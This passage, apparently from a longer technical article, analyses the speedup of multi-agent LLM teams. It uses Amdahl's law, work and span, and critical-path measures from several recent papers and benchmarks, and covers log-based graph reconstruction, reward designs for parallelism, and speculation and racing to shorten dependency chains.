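Overhead has to be measured before a prediction can include it. *MPAC* (2026) uses timers to split each benchmark run into decision time, when an agent waits for the model's response, and coordination overhead, when it waits for another agent or redoes work. A new protocol reduced the overhead from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, and the run finished 4.8 times as fast. However, agents in the baseline took turns and a person mediated between them, so part of the speedup probably comes from letting agents work at the same time.

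Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, propose a shortcut that combines all overhead in one number, the orchestration efficiency E. It scales down the number of agents N in Amdahl's law, where F is the parallel share of the work:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N × E))

If F and E are both 0.8, 4 agents give a speedup of 2.22 and 16 agents give 3.81. The researchers describe the formula as a heuristic and haven't calibrated it. They note that many combinations of F, N and E can produce the same measured speedup, so fitting the formula to a finished run doesn't validate it.

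The porting example shows why E is hard to use for prediction. With an hour of relearning, six agents take 10 hours, so E is 0.75. With that E, the formula predicts 14 hours for three agents, but they need only 13. A constant E also implies that adding an agent always saves some time.

The paper's rule for the best number of agents has a more basic error. In the paper's example, the rule recommends stopping at five agents, where adding one more should increase the speedup by 1. But the paper's own formula for the slope gives an increase of only about 0.25 at that point, and 0.69 even at one agent.

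### Failed runs

Overhead can also include failed work. On one benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that giving each file to a separate agent raised the cost by 60% without improving the code. Claude Code's agent teams, a commercial feature for running several coding agents together, finished fastest but passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than the sequential version passed.

Nikolaev ran a larger test of his system for declaring edits in advance, with 30 pairs of coding tasks and three runs of each pair. The tasks conflicted in half of the pairs. These pairs passed in 3 of 45 runs when agents worked in parallel without the system, and in 27 of 45 when they worked in sequence. The other pairs passed in 18 of 45 runs either way.

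Suppose each task takes an hour and someone reruns a pair until it passes. If each rerun has the same chance of success as the first run, a conflicting pair takes an average of 15 hours in parallel and 3.3 hours in sequence. A pair without a conflict averages 2.5 hours in parallel and 5 in sequence. These figures are rough, because some pairs are harder than others, so real reruns would probably not be independent.

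In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), communication between parallel agents raised the cost and closed only part of the gap between parallel and single-agent results. A single hand-off from one agent to the other closed most or all of the gap.

### Uncertain durations and joins

A plan usually lists one duration for each step, the average. Adding these averages along a chain of steps gives the chain's average duration, but this method fails at a join, where one step waits for several branches.

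The porting job in the first section was planned to take 9 hours, but it took about 10 on average when each module took 2 or 4 hours with equal chance. Early and late finishes don't cancel out at a join, because integration has to wait for every module. One late module delays integration, but an early one saves no time if another is still running.

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) gives the expected time of a parallel stage with two branches as E[max(Ti, Tj)], where Ti and Tj are the branch times. This is the average of whichever time is longer in each run. A plan instead uses the longer of the two average times. That estimate is too low unless the same branch always finishes last, because the stage always takes at least as long as either branch.

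The error grows with the number of branches. With the same modules, the slowest of two takes 3.5 hours on average, the slowest of three 3.75 and the slowest of six 3.97. The error is larger still if a few steps can go badly wrong. Suppose each module has a 90% chance of taking 2 hours and a 10% chance of taking 12 because the agent gets stuck. The average is still 3 hours, so one agent working alone takes 24 hours on average. But an agent gets stuck on at least one of the six modules in 47% of jobs, so the porting stage takes 6.7 hours on average and the whole job takes 12.7. The expected speedup is therefore about 1.9, not 2.67.

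These calculations assume that the durations are independent. If a badly designed interface slows all six modules together, they might all take 2 hours or all take 4. The stage then takes 3 hours on average, which matches the plan.

The number of joins also matters, because agents may have to wait at each one.

### Speedups that researchers have measured

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) tests whether Amdahl's law predicts the speedup of real agent teams. Each team had one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams worked on a library of mathematical functions, a program that analyses sales data and a program that draws vector graphics.

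Each of these jobs had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one short function. The researchers chose the dependencies and made three versions of each job. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent and the other two formed a chain. In the mixed version, the chain had 10 subtasks, and in the serial version it had 16. They ran each combination five times.

In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks to agents before the run. As expected, the parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and the serial jobs gained almost nothing. The speedup on the parallel jobs was about 2.19, significantly below the Amdahl limits, which range from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the shortfall was not statistically significant.

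The real shortfall was probably larger, because Amdahl's law was too pessimistic for these jobs. The program gave the whole chain to one agent, so the others could do independent subtasks at the same time. If all subtasks take equally long, the limits for five agents are:

| Version of the job | Amdahl's law | Work and span |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 1.67 | 2 |
| Serial | 1.19 | 1.25 |

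Part of the shortfall came from waiting for slow agents. The agents worked in rounds, so each round contained a join. In a typical round, the slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than the average, and this gap grew with team size.

Agents with nothing to do also kept sending messages. In one run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a teammate. This mainly raised costs: on the serial jobs, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as a single agent, with a speedup of 1.13.

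In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speedup across all jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. The agents overwrote each other's files and tried subtasks before the prerequisites were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same subtask in the same round. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, and the number of messages grew with team size. One advantage was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones, and the typical gap between the slowest agent and the average fell to 1.42 seconds.

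These teams may look worse than they would on longer jobs. Each subtask was a single function, so a message or a slow reply added a lot of time relative to the work, whereas an hour of relearning is small next to a module that takes a day. But the results probably overstate how well the teams that chose their own subtasks did. The researchers excluded runs that hit the limit on rounds and repeated them up to twice, and all 91 of these retries were for those teams.

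### Choosing between serial and parallel for each stage

A job can contain both stages that suit parallel work and stages that don't. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, describe a system that decides separately for each layer of the dependency graph. A layer is a group of subtasks whose prerequisites are all in earlier layers. For each layer, the system compares two costs:

serial cost = the sum of the subtasks

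parallel cost = the longest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the effort workers spend rediscovering what the orchestrator already knows. Alignment is the effort needed to make separately produced parts fit together, for example by using the same names and formats. In principle, a layer should run in parallel whenever the parallel cost is lower than the serial cost. Because the estimates are noisy, SquidAgent runs a layer in parallel only when the serial cost is more than 1.9 times the parallel cost.

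In the porting example, the six modules take 18 hours in series. In parallel they take 4 hours, including an hour of relearning and assuming no alignment. The ratio is 4.5, so the modules run in parallel. They would run in series instead if relearning and alignment together took about 6.5 hours or more.

SquidAgent measures the size of each subtask in predicted output tokens because models are bad at predicting how long a subtask will take. In a test on 59 subtasks, a model predicted both output tokens and time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

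SquidAgent also tries to reduce both overheads. Each worker starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it has little to rediscover, and SquidAgent counts re-exploration as zero. Before the workers start, the orchestrator writes down the conventions they must share, and SquidAgent uses the predicted length of that text as the alignment overhead.

On nine jobs, such as building a game or writing a mathematics textbook, SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took 1,232, or 2.6 times as long. The comparison included six other systems, and all eight used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model gave SquidAgent and Claude Code almost the same quality scores, 98.2% and 97.1%.

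SquidAgent also produced 2.2 times as many words per second, the paper's main measure, but a system can score higher on that measure by writing more. Two other systems finished sooner, in 229 and 313 seconds, but they wrote only about a quarter as many words and scored much lower on quality.

The textbook job illustrates the rule. SquidAgent wrote the six chapters in parallel, with a ratio of 5.09. It wrote the four appendices serially, with a ratio of 1.45, because they had to cite the exact theorem numbers and notation of every chapter. Forcing the appendices to run in parallel reduced output from 45–51 words per second to 34–41.

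On four jobs with several layers, running every layer in parallel reduced output by 32%. Parallel runs still averaged about 29 words per second on these jobs, compared with about 22 for Claude Code. The overheads reduced the gain from parallel work but did not cancel it.

The threshold of 1.9 has weaker support. The researchers chose it using the textbook job, one of the nine test jobs. In the main experiment, a layer of workshop handouts had a ratio of 2.00 and ran in parallel. When the planner replanned the job three more times, the ratio was between 1.53 and 1.88, so the rule would have run the layer serially. On three outside jobs, which offered less parallel work, SquidAgent was only 1.48 times as fast as Claude Code.

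The results may not carry over to agent tasks that last many hours. Token counts leave out the time spent running tests, searching or waiting for other programs, and Claude Code's longest run took only 38 minutes. SquidAgent also waits for a whole layer to finish before it starts the next. Suppose one chain has a 5-hour step followed by a 1-hour step, and another has the same steps in reverse order. The span is 6 hours, but running the job in layers takes 10 hours.

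### Choosing the number of agents

For a deadline of D hours, the planner should check the span first, including any overhead on the longest chain. If the span is longer than D, no number of agents can meet the deadline, and someone has to shorten the chain itself. Otherwise, the bounds from the first section give a range:

at least T1/D agents are necessary

(T1 − T∞)/(D − T∞) agents are always enough

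With no overhead and a 12-hour deadline, these give 24/12 = 2 agents and 15/3 = 5 agents for the porting job. The actual schedule needs 3.

The planner should then account for overhead and uncertainty, and consider the chance of meeting the deadline as well as the average finishing time. The table does this for the porting job. Each subagent needs an hour to relearn the code, each module is equally likely to take 2 or 4 hours, and an agent that finishes a module starts the next one immediately. Subagents do all the porting except in the first row, where one agent does the whole job and relearns nothing.

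| Agents porting | Planned finish (h) | Average finish (h) | Chance of finishing within 13 h | Average agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0% | 24 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.8 | 2% | 26 |
| 3 | 13 | 14.1 | 42% | 27 |
| 4 | 13 | 13.0 | 83% | 28 |
| 5 | 13 | 12.1 | 98% | 29 |
| 6 | 10 | 11.0 | 100% | 30 |

A planner who used the average durations would choose three agents for a 13-hour deadline and have a 42% chance of meeting it. The planner would also see no value in a fourth or fifth agent, because there would still be a second batch of modules. In practice the extra agents help, because some agent usually finishes its first module after 2 hours and can start one of the remaining modules early. Two more agent-hours raise the chance of meeting the deadline to 98%.

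If there is no deadline and only compute matters, one agent is the best choice, because every subagent adds an hour of relearning. If finishing sooner also matters, the planner should add agents as long as the hours saved are worth more than the agent-hours added. Replacing the single agent with two subagents adds 2 agent-hours and saves about 7 hours. Each further subagent up to the sixth adds 1 agent-hour and saves between 0.9 and 2.7 hours. The planner should therefore use six subagents if finishing an hour sooner is worth more than about 1.1 agent-hours. A seventh wouldn't help because it would have no module to port.

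The right number of agents depends heavily on the overhead, and also on how the provider charges. If relearning took 8 hours instead of 1, six agents would still finish 7 hours sooner than one agent according to the plan, but they would use 72 agent-hours instead of 24. If the provider charges for all six agents throughout, including idle time, the team would pay for 60 agent-hours under the original 10-hour plan instead of 30.

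The planner can't always start small and add agents later. Three subagents on the porting job finish their first modules around hour 6, when only three modules are left, and the same agents can port those. In a job with hundreds of modules, timing the first few would give the planner measured times for relearning and porting early enough to change the number of agents.

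## Measuring work and span from the log of a run

The predictions so far have relied on estimates of durations and overhead. After a run, a log of what each agent did and when can replace the estimates. It also shows which chain of steps determined the finishing time, and what the agents were doing during those steps.

### Rebuilding the graph

The log needs an entry for every model call, tool call and subagent, with its start time, its end time and the agent it belongs to. Each entry should also list the results it used, so that readers can tell which entries had to wait for others. A subagent's entry overlaps with the model and tool calls inside it, so the total work should include only the calls. When agents run on several machines, the clocks have to match, or a result may appear to arrive before the subagent produced it.

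The planner then draws the arrows. Within one agent, they run from each model call to the tool calls it starts, and from those tool calls to the next model call, which reads their results. When an orchestrator delegates to a subagent, one arrow runs from the delegating call to the subagent's first model call, and another runs from the subagent's last call to the first orchestrator call that uses the result.

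To find the longest chain, the planner starts at the entry that finished last, moves to whichever of its dependencies finished latest, and repeats this until reaching the start of the run. A gap between two entries on the chain is time when the later one was ready but had not started, for example because a test machine was busy. The entries and gaps on the chain cover the whole run without overlapping, so they add up to the elapsed time.

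Finally, the planner sorts the time on the chain by what the agents were doing. Suppose six subagents port one module each, and the log shows the chain below. The last column covers instructions, relearning and merging, which make up the coordination overhead other than waiting. A log records model calls but not their purpose, so a person or a model has to label these entries.

| Step on the chain | Start to end (h) | Thinking | Tools | Waiting | Sharing the job |
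|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix interfaces | 0 to 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Write instructions | 2 to 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Port the slowest module | 2.2 to 6.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrate | 6.7 to 9.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Test | 9.4 to 11.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Coordination overhead, including the half hour spent queuing for a test machine, took 1.9 of the 11.4 hours. The orchestrator's log would show only that it waited 4.5 hours for its subagents. To explain that wait, the planner has to follow the arrows into the log of the slowest subagent. If the other five subagents took between 3.2 and 3.6 hours, speeding up the slowest subagent would save at most 0.9 hours, because another subagent would then finish last.

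Suppose the calls of all seven agents add up to 27.9 hours of work. Work divided by the critical path is then 27.9/11.4, or about 2.45. But one agent would have needed 24 hours, so the speedup was only 24/11.4, or about 2.1. The ratio is higher because it includes the 3.9 hours the agents spent sharing the job, which a single agent would not have needed.

Like a transcript, a log shows too many arrows, so the measured chain can be longer than the job requires. To estimate the span of the job itself, the planner can delete the unnecessary arrows, ignore the gaps and rerun the forward pass on the measured durations.

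### Counting steps instead of hours

Most published measures count steps or tokens, because clock time depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. Steps are a fair substitute when model calls take up most of the time. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) cites a finding that model calls account for 75% to 94% of the time that agents spend on tasks in graphical interfaces. However, as the context grows, later steps can take up to three times as long as early ones.

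*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on one of its models, defines critical steps for a team in which an orchestrator starts groups of subagents. It divides the run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts one group.

critical steps = the sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use nearly the same formula for "critical-path cost". They count tool calls and leave out the final step in which a subagent writes its report. They add up every agent's steps to get the "sequential-equivalent cost", which is the work measured in steps, and divide it by the critical-path cost to get the "idealized speedup". They note that this speedup leaves out differences in how long tools take, communication time and competition for resources.

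Suppose an orchestrator takes 10 steps itself and delegates twice. The subagents in the first group take 12, 8 and 5 steps, and those in the second take 6 and 20.

work = 10 + (12 + 8 + 5) + (6 + 20) = 61 steps

critical path = 10 + 12 + 20 = 42 steps

idealized speedup = 61/42 ≈ 1.45

Suppose a single agent can do the same job in 35 steps because it doesn't have to write instructions or review other agents' reports. The team needs 42 steps in sequence, 20% more, so it is slower despite its ratio of 1.45. That ratio compares the team with a single agent that would take every step the team took.

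The team still finishes first in clock time if the single agent's steps take more than 20% longer on average because its context is longer. This is one reason to keep timestamps in the log.

Yu and colleagues compare a team's speed with that of an actual single-agent run. Their benchmark, ParaGUIBench, has 233 desktop tasks, such as comparing prices across online stores or editing a folder of spreadsheets. A planner sends subtasks to as many as five workers, each with its own desktop, and waits for all of them to return before starting another round. The number of critical-path steps is the sum, over all rounds, of the steps taken by the longest-running worker in each round. The step reduction ratio is the number of steps a single agent takes divided by the team's critical-path steps. The parallelism degree is the workers' total steps divided by the critical-path steps, much like the idealized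 speedup.

These counts leave out the orchestrator's calls, and the omission can change the result. In the example, the workers' critical path has 12 + 20 = 32 steps, so the step reduction ratio is 35/32, or about 1.09. The team appears faster than the single agent only because the orchestrator's 10 steps are missing.

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, measure the critical path inside a model's reasoning. In their system, AsyncThink, one instance can hand a question to another (a fork), keep thinking, and later ask for the answer (a join). If the answer isn't ready, the first instance pauses. Critical-path latency counts the tokens that instances must generate one after another, so at each join it takes whichever is later, the organizer reaching the join or the worker finishing:

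latency at a join = max(organizer's time to reach the join, time of the fork + length of the worker's answer)

Suppose the organizer writes 100 tokens and forks a question whose answer takes 400 tokens. It writes another 250 tokens while the worker answers, then joins and writes a final 50. The join happens at max(350, 500) = 500, so the latency is 550 tokens, while the work is 800. The formula in *Kimi K2.5* would also give 800, because it adds the organizer's steps to those of the longest-running subagent even when they overlap. Critical-path latency is therefore more accurate when an orchestrator keeps working while its subagents run. It leaves out the effects of the hardware and the software that runs the model and, since it counts only generated tokens, the time an instance needs to read a returned answer.

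*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures runs in clock time. Its Parallelism Gain is the time a run would take if its parts ran in sequence, divided by the time it actually took. Its Parallelism Rate is the average number of subagents running at once. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators on eight types of task, and didn't let the orchestrators use tools. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate.

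Gao and colleagues conclude that reducing waiting and repeated work saves more time than running more subagents. The advice is sensible, but their comparison of the rate and the gain is weak evidence for it. Three subagents that run for the same hour do three hours of work in one hour, so the rate and the gain should both be about 3. If the two measures rank models differently, the cause may be a detail of the calculation, such as whether a subagent counts as running while it waits for a slow tool. Repeated work would also increase the gain if the sequential time comes from the team's own run.

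| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Value in the 61-step example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical steps (*Kimi K2.5*) | Orchestrator's steps plus the longest subagent in each group | Length of each step; overlap between orchestrator and subagents | 42 steps |
| Critical-path cost and idealized speedup (Wu and colleagues) | The same, in tool calls | The same, plus the subagents' final reports | 42 steps; 1.45 |
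| Critical-path steps and step reduction ratio (Yu and colleagues) | Longest worker in each round; steps of a separate single agent | Planner's calls; length of each step | 32 steps; 1.09 |
| Critical-path latency (Chi and colleagues) | Generated tokens on the longest chain, allowing for overlap | Tools, hardware, reading returned answers | Needs token counts |
| Parallelism Gain (Gao and colleagues) | Clock time | Whether a single agent would have needed the same work | Needs timestamps |

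### Redundant subagents and a misleading ratio

Suppose the orchestrator in the example adds two subagents to its first group, and both repeat the search that already takes 12 steps. The work rises from 61 to 85 steps while the critical path stays at 42. The idealized speedup therefore rises from 1.45 to 2.02, but the job finishes no sooner and costs more. Wu and colleagues warn about this and read the ratio alongside answer quality, critical-path cost and total tokens.

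Work doesn't have to be an exact copy to have this effect. In one run they describe, the orchestrator had to identify a cricket match from several clues. It narrowed the search to five matches and sent a subagent to check each one. As with the crash that had three possible causes, a single agent could stop once it found the right answer, which would take three checks on average if the order is random. If all checks take equally long, the ratio for this stage is 5, but the team is on average only three times as fast as a single agent.

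A higher idealized speedup doesn't necessarily mean a shorter critical path or better accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested several models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long web searches. Qwen3.8-Max had an idealized speedup of 1.67 and a critical path of 159 steps. Ling-3-Flash, before they trained it, had a slightly higher speedup of 1.69, but its critical path was 251 steps. It was also no more accurate with subagents, answering 58.0% of questions correctly with them and 59.0% without. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the lowest speedup, 1.39.

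Yu and colleagues report an even clearer case. Their planner achieved a parallelism degree of 2.13, but the team needed 38.7 critical-path steps on average, while its worker model, Seed-1.8, needed 36.7 working alone. The team's critical path was therefore about 5% longer, even without counting the planner's calls. However, the team solved 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 27.9% for Seed-1.8 alone.

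Part of the explanation is that Seed-1.8 often gave up early with a wrong answer, which made its average run short. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both systems solved:

| Tasks that both solved | Team's critical path (steps) | Seed-1.8 alone (steps) | Step reduction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (29 tasks) | 31.7 | 43.1 | 1.36 |
| Web search (13 tasks) | 31.1 | 25.6 | 0.82 |

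The samples are small, but they suggest the team saved time on shopping tasks, where each worker could take a different store, and lost time on searches that a single agent could finish quickly. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, the team solved 12.9 percentage points more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent they tested, in roughly half the steps (38.7 compared with 75.9). The team did better as a system than Claude alone, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from working in parallel, because the models differ too.

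### Waiting for the whole group

The opposite error makes a job look more sequential than it is. In the 61-step example, the orchestrator started its second group only after every subagent in the first had returned. Suppose the 20-step subagent needed only the result of the 5-step one, and the 6-step subagent needed only the result of the 12-step one. If the orchestrator had started each as soon as its input was ready, the longest chain would have been:

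10 + 5 + 20 = 35 steps

The measured critical path of 42 steps is correct for this run, but 7 of those steps come from waiting for the group. Without them, the team would match the single agent's 35 steps. The same thing happened in the earlier porting run, where the orchestrator sent out the modules in two batches. The critical path measured from that log would be 16 hours, although the job's span is 11 hours.

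A planner can detect unnecessary waiting by calculating the span twice from one log. The first calculation keeps every arrow from the run, including those from subagents whose results the next step didn't use. The second keeps only arrows along which a result passed. Any difference between the two spans is time that a better schedule could save.

The formula in *Kimi K2.5* can also introduce error because it assumes that the orchestrator waits for every group. It would still give 42 steps if the orchestrator had started the 20-step subagent early. An analyst who doesn't know how the system schedules its subagents should use timestamps or a calculation that follows each join, such as AsyncThink's.

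Yu and colleagues' planner always waits for the whole round to finish. They sorted their tasks by dependency and measured a parallelism degree of 1.09 on tasks with no independent parts, 2.19 on tasks whose parts were fully independent, and 2.28 on tasks where some parts needed earlier results. These figures show that the planner recognized which tasks it could divide. The tasks themselves may allow more parallelism than was measured, because the team had at most five workers and the waits lengthened the chain.

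### Training agents to shorten the chain

Moonshot and the AsyncThink researchers also used these measures to train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, because you can't tell from a team's final result which agent was at fault. It capped the number of critical steps in a run but did not include them in the reward. Under a cap of 100 critical steps, a single agent gets 100 steps. An orchestrator that takes 10 steps itself and starts three groups of ten subagents, one after another, can give each subagent 30 steps, for a total of 910. Moonshot also chose training tasks that were difficult to finish in a fixed number of sequential steps, such as searching many sources, but didn't tell the model to delegate.

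The reward was for completing the task well, with two temporary bonuses. One was for starting subagents, because orchestrators can default to doing everything themselves, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The other was for subtasks that the subagents finished, because the first bonus alone could lead an orchestrator to start many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero over training.

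Accuracy and the number of subagents running in parallel both rose during training. The published curves don't show how much of either increase came from the step limit, the bonuses or the choice of tasks. The limit also doesn't discourage waste, because an extra subagent adds no critical steps unless it runs longer than the others in its group.

On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, the trained team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. The team also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and its advantage grew as the target rose from 30% to 70%. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as a saving in execution time, but the announcement on the Kimi website describes it as a saving in critical steps. Clock time would fall by the same factor only if steps took equally long in both systems. The website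 also claims an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests but doesn't explain how the company timed them.

The reward in AsyncThink includes the critical path directly. Chi and colleagues add up the number of instances at work at each moment and divide by the critical-path latency to get the average number at work, η. Their bonus for a team of up to c instances is:

bonus = min(η/c, τ)/τ

Here τ is a ceiling above which more parallel work does not increase the reward. Without it, the model could raise its reward by keeping instances busy with pointless work, which is easier than finding correct answers. The model also receives a reward for correct answers and a penalty for using forks and joins incorrectly.

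Chi and colleagues repeated the training without the bonus, so their comparison is the most direct evidence of what such a reward changes. The table gives averages over five runs. On the mathematics problems, the team had up to four instances, so a share of 25% means only one was working on average.

| Task and training | Correct answers | Average share of instances at work | Critical-path latency (tokens) |
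|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with bonus | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1,460 |
| Mathematics, without bonus | 71.3% | 26.1% | 1,933 |
| Number puzzles, with bonus | 89.0% | 64.7% | 4,525 |
| Number puzzles, without bonus | 85.3% | 61.3% | 6,251 |

Without the bonus, the model almost stopped working in parallel on the mathematics problems, and its critical path was 32% longer. Accuracy fell less. With the bonus, AsyncThink matched or slightly beat a vote among four independent attempts, with 28% lower latency. The model had only 4 billion parameters and the tasks involved no tools, so the result may not carry over to agents that spend hours on a job.

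Wu and colleagues deliberately kept cost out of the reward, so that they didn't have to decide how much accuracy a saved step is worth. In their method, LEAD-RL, the whole team earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. Another model judges whether each subagent's report helped, harmed or did neither. A helpful report doesn't lose credit when the team fails, and a harmful one doesn't gain credit when the team succeeds. They compared this method with two alternatives on BrowseComp, starting from the same model:

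| Training | Correct answers | Critical path (steps) | Idealized speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| All agents, same credit for everyone | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| All agents, credit adjusted by report (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

Training only the orchestrator increased the speedup ratio, but the critical path grew longer and accuracy fell, so the ratio alone would have been misleading. The critical path was 24.5% shorter with LEAD-RL than with equal-credit training, although LEAD-RL's reward didn't favour short paths. Wu and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator repeated fewer searches because the reports were more reliable, but they didn't measure this.

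On a fixed set of test questions, the two alternative methods produced much longer critical paths as training went on, while LEAD-RL kept the path roughly constant as its accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points. In the training data, however, LEAD-RL's critical path also began to grow faster after about 50 updates, with no lasting gain in accuracy. The last version of a model may therefore not be the best, so Wu and colleagues recommend choosing which version to keep by both accuracy and critical-path length.

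## Shortening the longest chain of dependent steps

With six agents, the porting job takes 9 hours, and a seventh agent doesn't help. Finishing sooner requires shortening the longest chain, and speeding up a step doesn't always do that. If an agent ports one module in 1.5 hours instead of 3, integration still can't start until the other five are done, so the job still takes 9 hours. Halving the time for all six modules saves 1.5 hours. Halving integration and testing saves 2 hours, although those two steps take only 4 of the 24 hours of work.

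The best step to speed up depends on the number of agents, because with few agents the total work still matters:

| Change | Hours saved, 1 agent | Hours saved, 3 agents | Hours saved, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve one module | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve all six modules | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Halve integration and testing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With enough agents, a change shortens the job only if it shortens every critical path. The interfaces, integration and testing are on all six paths, but each module is on only one. When a single step gets faster:

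new span = max(longest chain through the step − hours saved on the step, longest chain that avoids the step)

The critical path can therefore move after a change. In the version of the job where the second module needs the first one's data model, the span is 12 hours. Halving the time for the first module reduces the span to 10.5 hours, and then halving the second reduces it to 9. The chains through the other four modules also take 9 hours, so speeding up the first two further doesn't shorten the span. The planner has to repeat the forward and backward passes after each change.

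### Settling shared decisions early

Faster agents would shorten the 12-hour version, but so would removing a dependency. The second module needs only the data model from the first. If the agent that defines the interfaces spends another half hour deciding on the data model, the second module no longer has to wait for the first, and the span falls from 12 hours to 9.5. The total work hardly changes, because an agent would have had to make that decision anyway.

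The extra half hour delays all six modules, so it's worthwhile only because it removes a 3-hour wait. The method also can't remove a dependency when the later step needs something that doesn't exist yet, such as the identifier of a server that no agent has created.

An early decision can also be wrong, and if agents discover the mistake only at integration, they may have to redo up to 18 hours of porting. Porting one module first as a trial would catch some mistakes, but it would add 3 hours to this job. In a job with hundreds of modules, a trial would add proportionally much less.

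### Starting on a guess

An agent can also start a step before its input is certain and discard the result if the guess was wrong. Computer scientists call this speculation. In the earlier case, a person needs an hour to approve the interfaces, so the porting job takes 10 hours. Six agents could start porting at hour 2 without waiting for approval. If the person approves, the job takes 9 hours. If the person asks for changes, each agent discards an hour of work, and the job finishes at the same time as if they had waited.

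If the probability of approval is p, the agents save p hours and waste 6 × (1 − p) agent-hours on average. At p = 0.8, they save 0.8 hours and waste 1.2 agent-hours. At p = 0.5, they save 0.5 hours and waste 3 agent-hours. This assumes that agents can discard their work cleanly, which isn't true if one of them has already sent an email or changed a live database.

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies speculation inside a single agent. Waiting for tools took 16% to 37% of the elapsed time on three benchmarks, and 35% to 61% in an earlier paper it cites. *SPORK* also mentions in passing that only 15% to 25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could run in parallel with the previous call. If that is typical, most of a single agent's run is one long chain, and running independent calls in parallel removes little of the waiting.

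SPORK starts the tool earlier instead. As soon as the model begins to reason, SPORK starts a second copy of the generation from the same context and makes it write a tool call immediately. If the copy gives every part of the tool's name a probability of at least 90%, SPORK runs the call while the original continues reasoning. Otherwise, SPORK tries again after more reasoning. When the original writes its own call, SPORK compares the two. If the name and all the arguments match, the agent uses the result of the early call. If not, SPORK discards that result and runs the original's call.

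Guessing a tool call earlier leaves more time to run the tool while the model is still reasoning, but makes a wrong guess more likely. With Qwen3-32B, the first guess named the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, the first guess had both the right tool and exactly the right arguments only 7.6% of the time. That share rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end, when there was hardly any time left to save.

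Speculation saves time on average if

share of turns with an accepted guess × time hidden per accepted guess > cost of guessing per turn

On GAIA, SPORK accepted a guess in about 37% of turns, and each guess takes about 0.35 seconds, so an accepted guess has to hide at least 0.95 seconds of waiting to avoid slowing the task down. If tools take a share f of the running time, even perfect guessing can speed up the task by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 1.58 on the benchmark with the longest waits.

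On 165 GAIA questions, SPORK reduced the median time from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of questions exceeded, fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. On a benchmark whose tool returns results in 0.9 seconds, the gain at the 95th percentile was only about 6%. When the model called a tool without reasoning first, the call had no reasoning to overlap with, and SPORK made the agent slower. SPORK also speculates only on tools that read information, so it wouldn't speed up an agent's code edits.

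Its gains probably don't carry over to tools that run for hours, because the overlap lasts only as long as the reasoning. An agent that thinks for 20 seconds before starting an hour-long test can save at most 20 seconds by overlapping the two. To save more, it has to guess the test's result and continue from that guess, as the six agents did with the approval.

### Racing copies of a step

If a step's duration varies from one attempt to the next, several agents can attempt it at once and the orchestrator can keep the first to finish. Take a module from the earlier example, which needs 2 or 4 hours with equal probability, or 3 on average. With three copies, the step takes 4 hours only if all three are slow, which happens once in eight cases:

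(7/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) = 2.25 hours

The three copies together use 6.75 agent-hours instead of 3, assuming the orchestrator stops the other two when the first one finishes.

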